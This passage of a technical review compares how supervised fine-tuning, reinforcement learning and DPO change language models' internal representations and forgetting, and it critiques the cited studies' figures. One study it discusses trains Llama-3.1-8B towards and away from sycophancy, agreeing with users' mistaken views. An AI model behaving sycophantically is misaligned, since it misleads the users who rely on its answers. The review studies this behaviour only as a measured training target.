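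Lai and colleagues had instead proposed that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with two further methods. One was a simple form of RL that trains only on the model's own right answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The other was SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, and it behaved like SFT. Sampling from the model itself therefore seems to matter more than learning from wrong answers.

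### Whether larger changes mean more forgetting

Changes in a model's activations predict forgetting much less well than changes in its outputs. In the digit experiment, the R² was 0.52 to 0.55 for the distance between activations and 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in the weights, compared with 0.96 for changes in the outputs, measured by KL. A network could therefore change a lot internally and forget little. These figures come from one small network, and activation distance also counts harmless changes such as rotation, but they are a reason not to treat the 0.56 similarity after SFT as a measure of lost ability.

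Numerical precision can also distort comparisons of weights. RL had appeared to change only a small part of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in their models, this was because a 16-bit number format rounded away many small updates. When they repeated the training in 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a small part of the weights.

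The learning rate may also explain part of SFT's forgetting, as Joshi and colleagues argue. This is compatible with RL's Razor, since the training examples and the training settings both affect how far a model's outputs move. Shenfeld and colleagues tried no SFT learning rate below 0.00001 on their language models, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap between SFT and RL.

The title of Chu and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is the best-known statement of the broader claim. The digit experiment counts against a literal reading, because SFT with well-chosen labels did better than RL. In other tests, models trained with RLVR fall behind their base models when both get many attempts, which also challenges the claim. RL may improve a model's usual answer on unfamiliar tasks and still reduce the range of problems it can sometimes solve.

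### Direct preference optimization

DPO learns from preferences without sampling from the model during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared it with SFT in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to show more or less of two behaviours: repeating itself and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken view. For each behaviour, they

1. used a sparse classifier to choose the neurons that best predicted it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy;
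2. found the main directions along which those neurons' activations varied;
3. compared the space spanned by these directions before and after training.

The overlap score is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two spaces, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The behaviour scores are the rate of repeated three-character sequences and the preference for sycophantic answers.

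| Aim of training | Overlap after SFT | Overlap after DPO | Behaviour after SFT | Behaviour after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Less repetition | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the representation of a behaviour, while "reward optimization" mostly changes how the model uses it. But all the reward optimization in these experiments was DPO, which barely changed the behaviour. The two sycophancy scores differ by 0.04 after DPO and by 0.32 after SFT. For repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat more repeated slightly less than the one trained to repeat less. DPO may have preserved the representations because it had little effect.

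The sycophancy checkpoints support the same conclusion. The two DPO runs trained towards opposite behaviours, yet both had an overlap of 0.95 after six steps, which had fallen only to 0.94 by step 60. Most of this small shift therefore seems unrelated to what the model was learning.

SFT may have changed the directions less than the word "rewriting" suggests. Wang, Yang and colleagues also measured how well the base model's directions separated examples with and without the behaviour after tuning. These directions achieved 81% to 97% of the separation that the SFT models' own directions did, so they were still useful. Running DPO after SFT didn't undo the change, and the overlap with the base model ended at 0.60 to 0.72.

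DPO is also a poor proxy for RL in general. SimPO, a related method, forgot about as much as SFT in the chemistry experiment, as one would expect if sampling from the model protects against forgetting.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked RL in more detail. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths with GRPO, saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps, and trained one SAE on activations from all of them. This gave each feature the same direction at every checkpoint, so they could compare how active it was over the course of training.

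The changes were gradual and mostly in the late layers. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity came in the first 50 steps. Features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and new steps in a solution became more active, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active.

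Much of what the model learned was how to present an answer. The reward required the model to mark its final answer in a set format, so the researchers scored it with and without that requirement. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model.

| Model | Right and correctly marked | Right, ignoring format | Marked in the required way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
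| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, but the figure is 114% by the strict scores in this table, and the difference between the steered and RL models is well within sampling error. A further 2,000 steps of RL raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format is ignored, so longer training did improve the model's maths. Switching off a set of arithmetic features in the RL model lowered its accuracy, but strengthening them in the starting model recovered little of the gain. RL may have taught the model to keep using these features throughout a solution, which a constant increase in their strength doesn't reproduce.

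These small changes fit RL's Razor, but there was no SFT run for comparison. The SAE also left about half of the variance unexplained, so RL could have changed features that the SAE didn't capture.

RL can still change how much a model relies on its internal connections. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four public SFT models of about 7 billion parameters with versions trained further. Two had gone through GRPO, one through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm, and one through DPO. To estimate how much a connection mattered on a maths problem, they computed

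importance ≈ −∇_H L · O

where O is the output that one component sends along the connection, H is the input of the component that receives it, and L is the model's loss on its own solution. This approximates how much the loss would rise without the connection.

On grade-school problems with the longest extracts, average importance rose by 13% after GRPO in DeepSeekMath and by 20% after PPO in Mistral, but fell by 1% after DPO in Qwen2.5. Importance generally became more evenly spread after all three methods. The researchers attribute the stronger effect of GRPO and PPO to sampling, reasoning that trying many solutions can lead a model to use more of its connections.

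The comparison can't establish that, because the DPO model came from a different family and was trained on different data from the others. It also included no models that had simply continued SFT for equally long. Using more connections on maths problems doesn't necessarily mean that a model's representations work on other tasks, so the result is only weak evidence against narrowing.

### Disturbance of unrelated features

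If SFT narrows representations, it should affect features unrelated to its training data. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) looked for such effects in the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B. Separate copies were fine-tuned on logical inference, maths, safety or tool use, with 50 examples for tool use and 2,000 for each of the others. Activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but at layer 22 the similarity of their sparse autoencoder (SAE) features was only 0.56 for inference and 0.71 for maths and safety.

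That contrast is smaller than it looks, because a small change in the activations can switch SAE features on or off even if little information is lost.

To see which features training had affected, Chopra found the main directions in which it had moved the activations, pushed the original activations along them and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the most affected features by topic. After maths training, five of the ten features examined at layer 7 were about things like unrelated trivia. After inference training, four of the ten at layer 22 were about programming.

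There are so few features that these proportions mean little unless we know how common each topic is in the whole dictionary. Testing pushes in random directions would have shown how often unrelated features switch anyway. For tool use at layer 22, the share of unrelated features depended on dictionary size, falling from 42.5% with the smallest SAE to 12% with the largest, perhaps because smaller SAEs combine several concepts in one feature. The change in how the SFT model represented Wikipedia paragraphs is better evidence that SFT affects unrelated material, and that experiment also included an RL model for comparison.

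### From maths problems to human preferences

None of these experiments used RL with a reward model of human preferences, which is the standard form of RLHF. The PPO model was trained with a reward model, but it scored the steps of maths solutions. How far the results apply to RLHF therefore depends on which parts of the training produced them.

RLHF also samples from the model, so it should share some of RL's tendency to stay close to the starting point. It usually adds a KL penalty, which both *RL's Razor* and the crosscoder comparison left out. But the theorem behind RL's Razor relies on many answers being equally right. A preference model gives almost every response a different score, so without a penalty, training would keep pushing towards the highest-scoring response, however unlikely it was at first.

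With the penalty, the best possible model under the RLHF objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose response A is three times as likely as B in the starting model, but the reward model scores B 0.2 higher. If β is 1, A is still about 2.5 times as likely as B after training. If β is 0.1, B becomes about 2.5 times as likely as A. How far RLHF moves a model therefore depends heavily on β and the spread of the scores, not just on who writes the answers.

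RLHF also covers a wider range of behaviour. Maths training can raise the reward quickly by changing how a model sets out its answers. Human preferences also concern tone, honesty and when to refuse, so RLHF may well change more features. Results from successive checkpoints suggest that preference training and RLVR have different effects. In OLMo 2, Davidson and colleagues found that DPO strengthened the instruction-following vectors, while the final RL stage had little effect on them.

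To isolate the effect of RLHF, a researcher could train copies of one SFT checkpoint with a preference reward model, using several values of the KL penalty β, and train other copies with RLVR on maths problems. The researcher could then compare models with equal KL divergence from the checkpoint by applying probes trained on the base model to text unrelated to either kind of training. This would show whether human preferences change representations more than maths rewards do.
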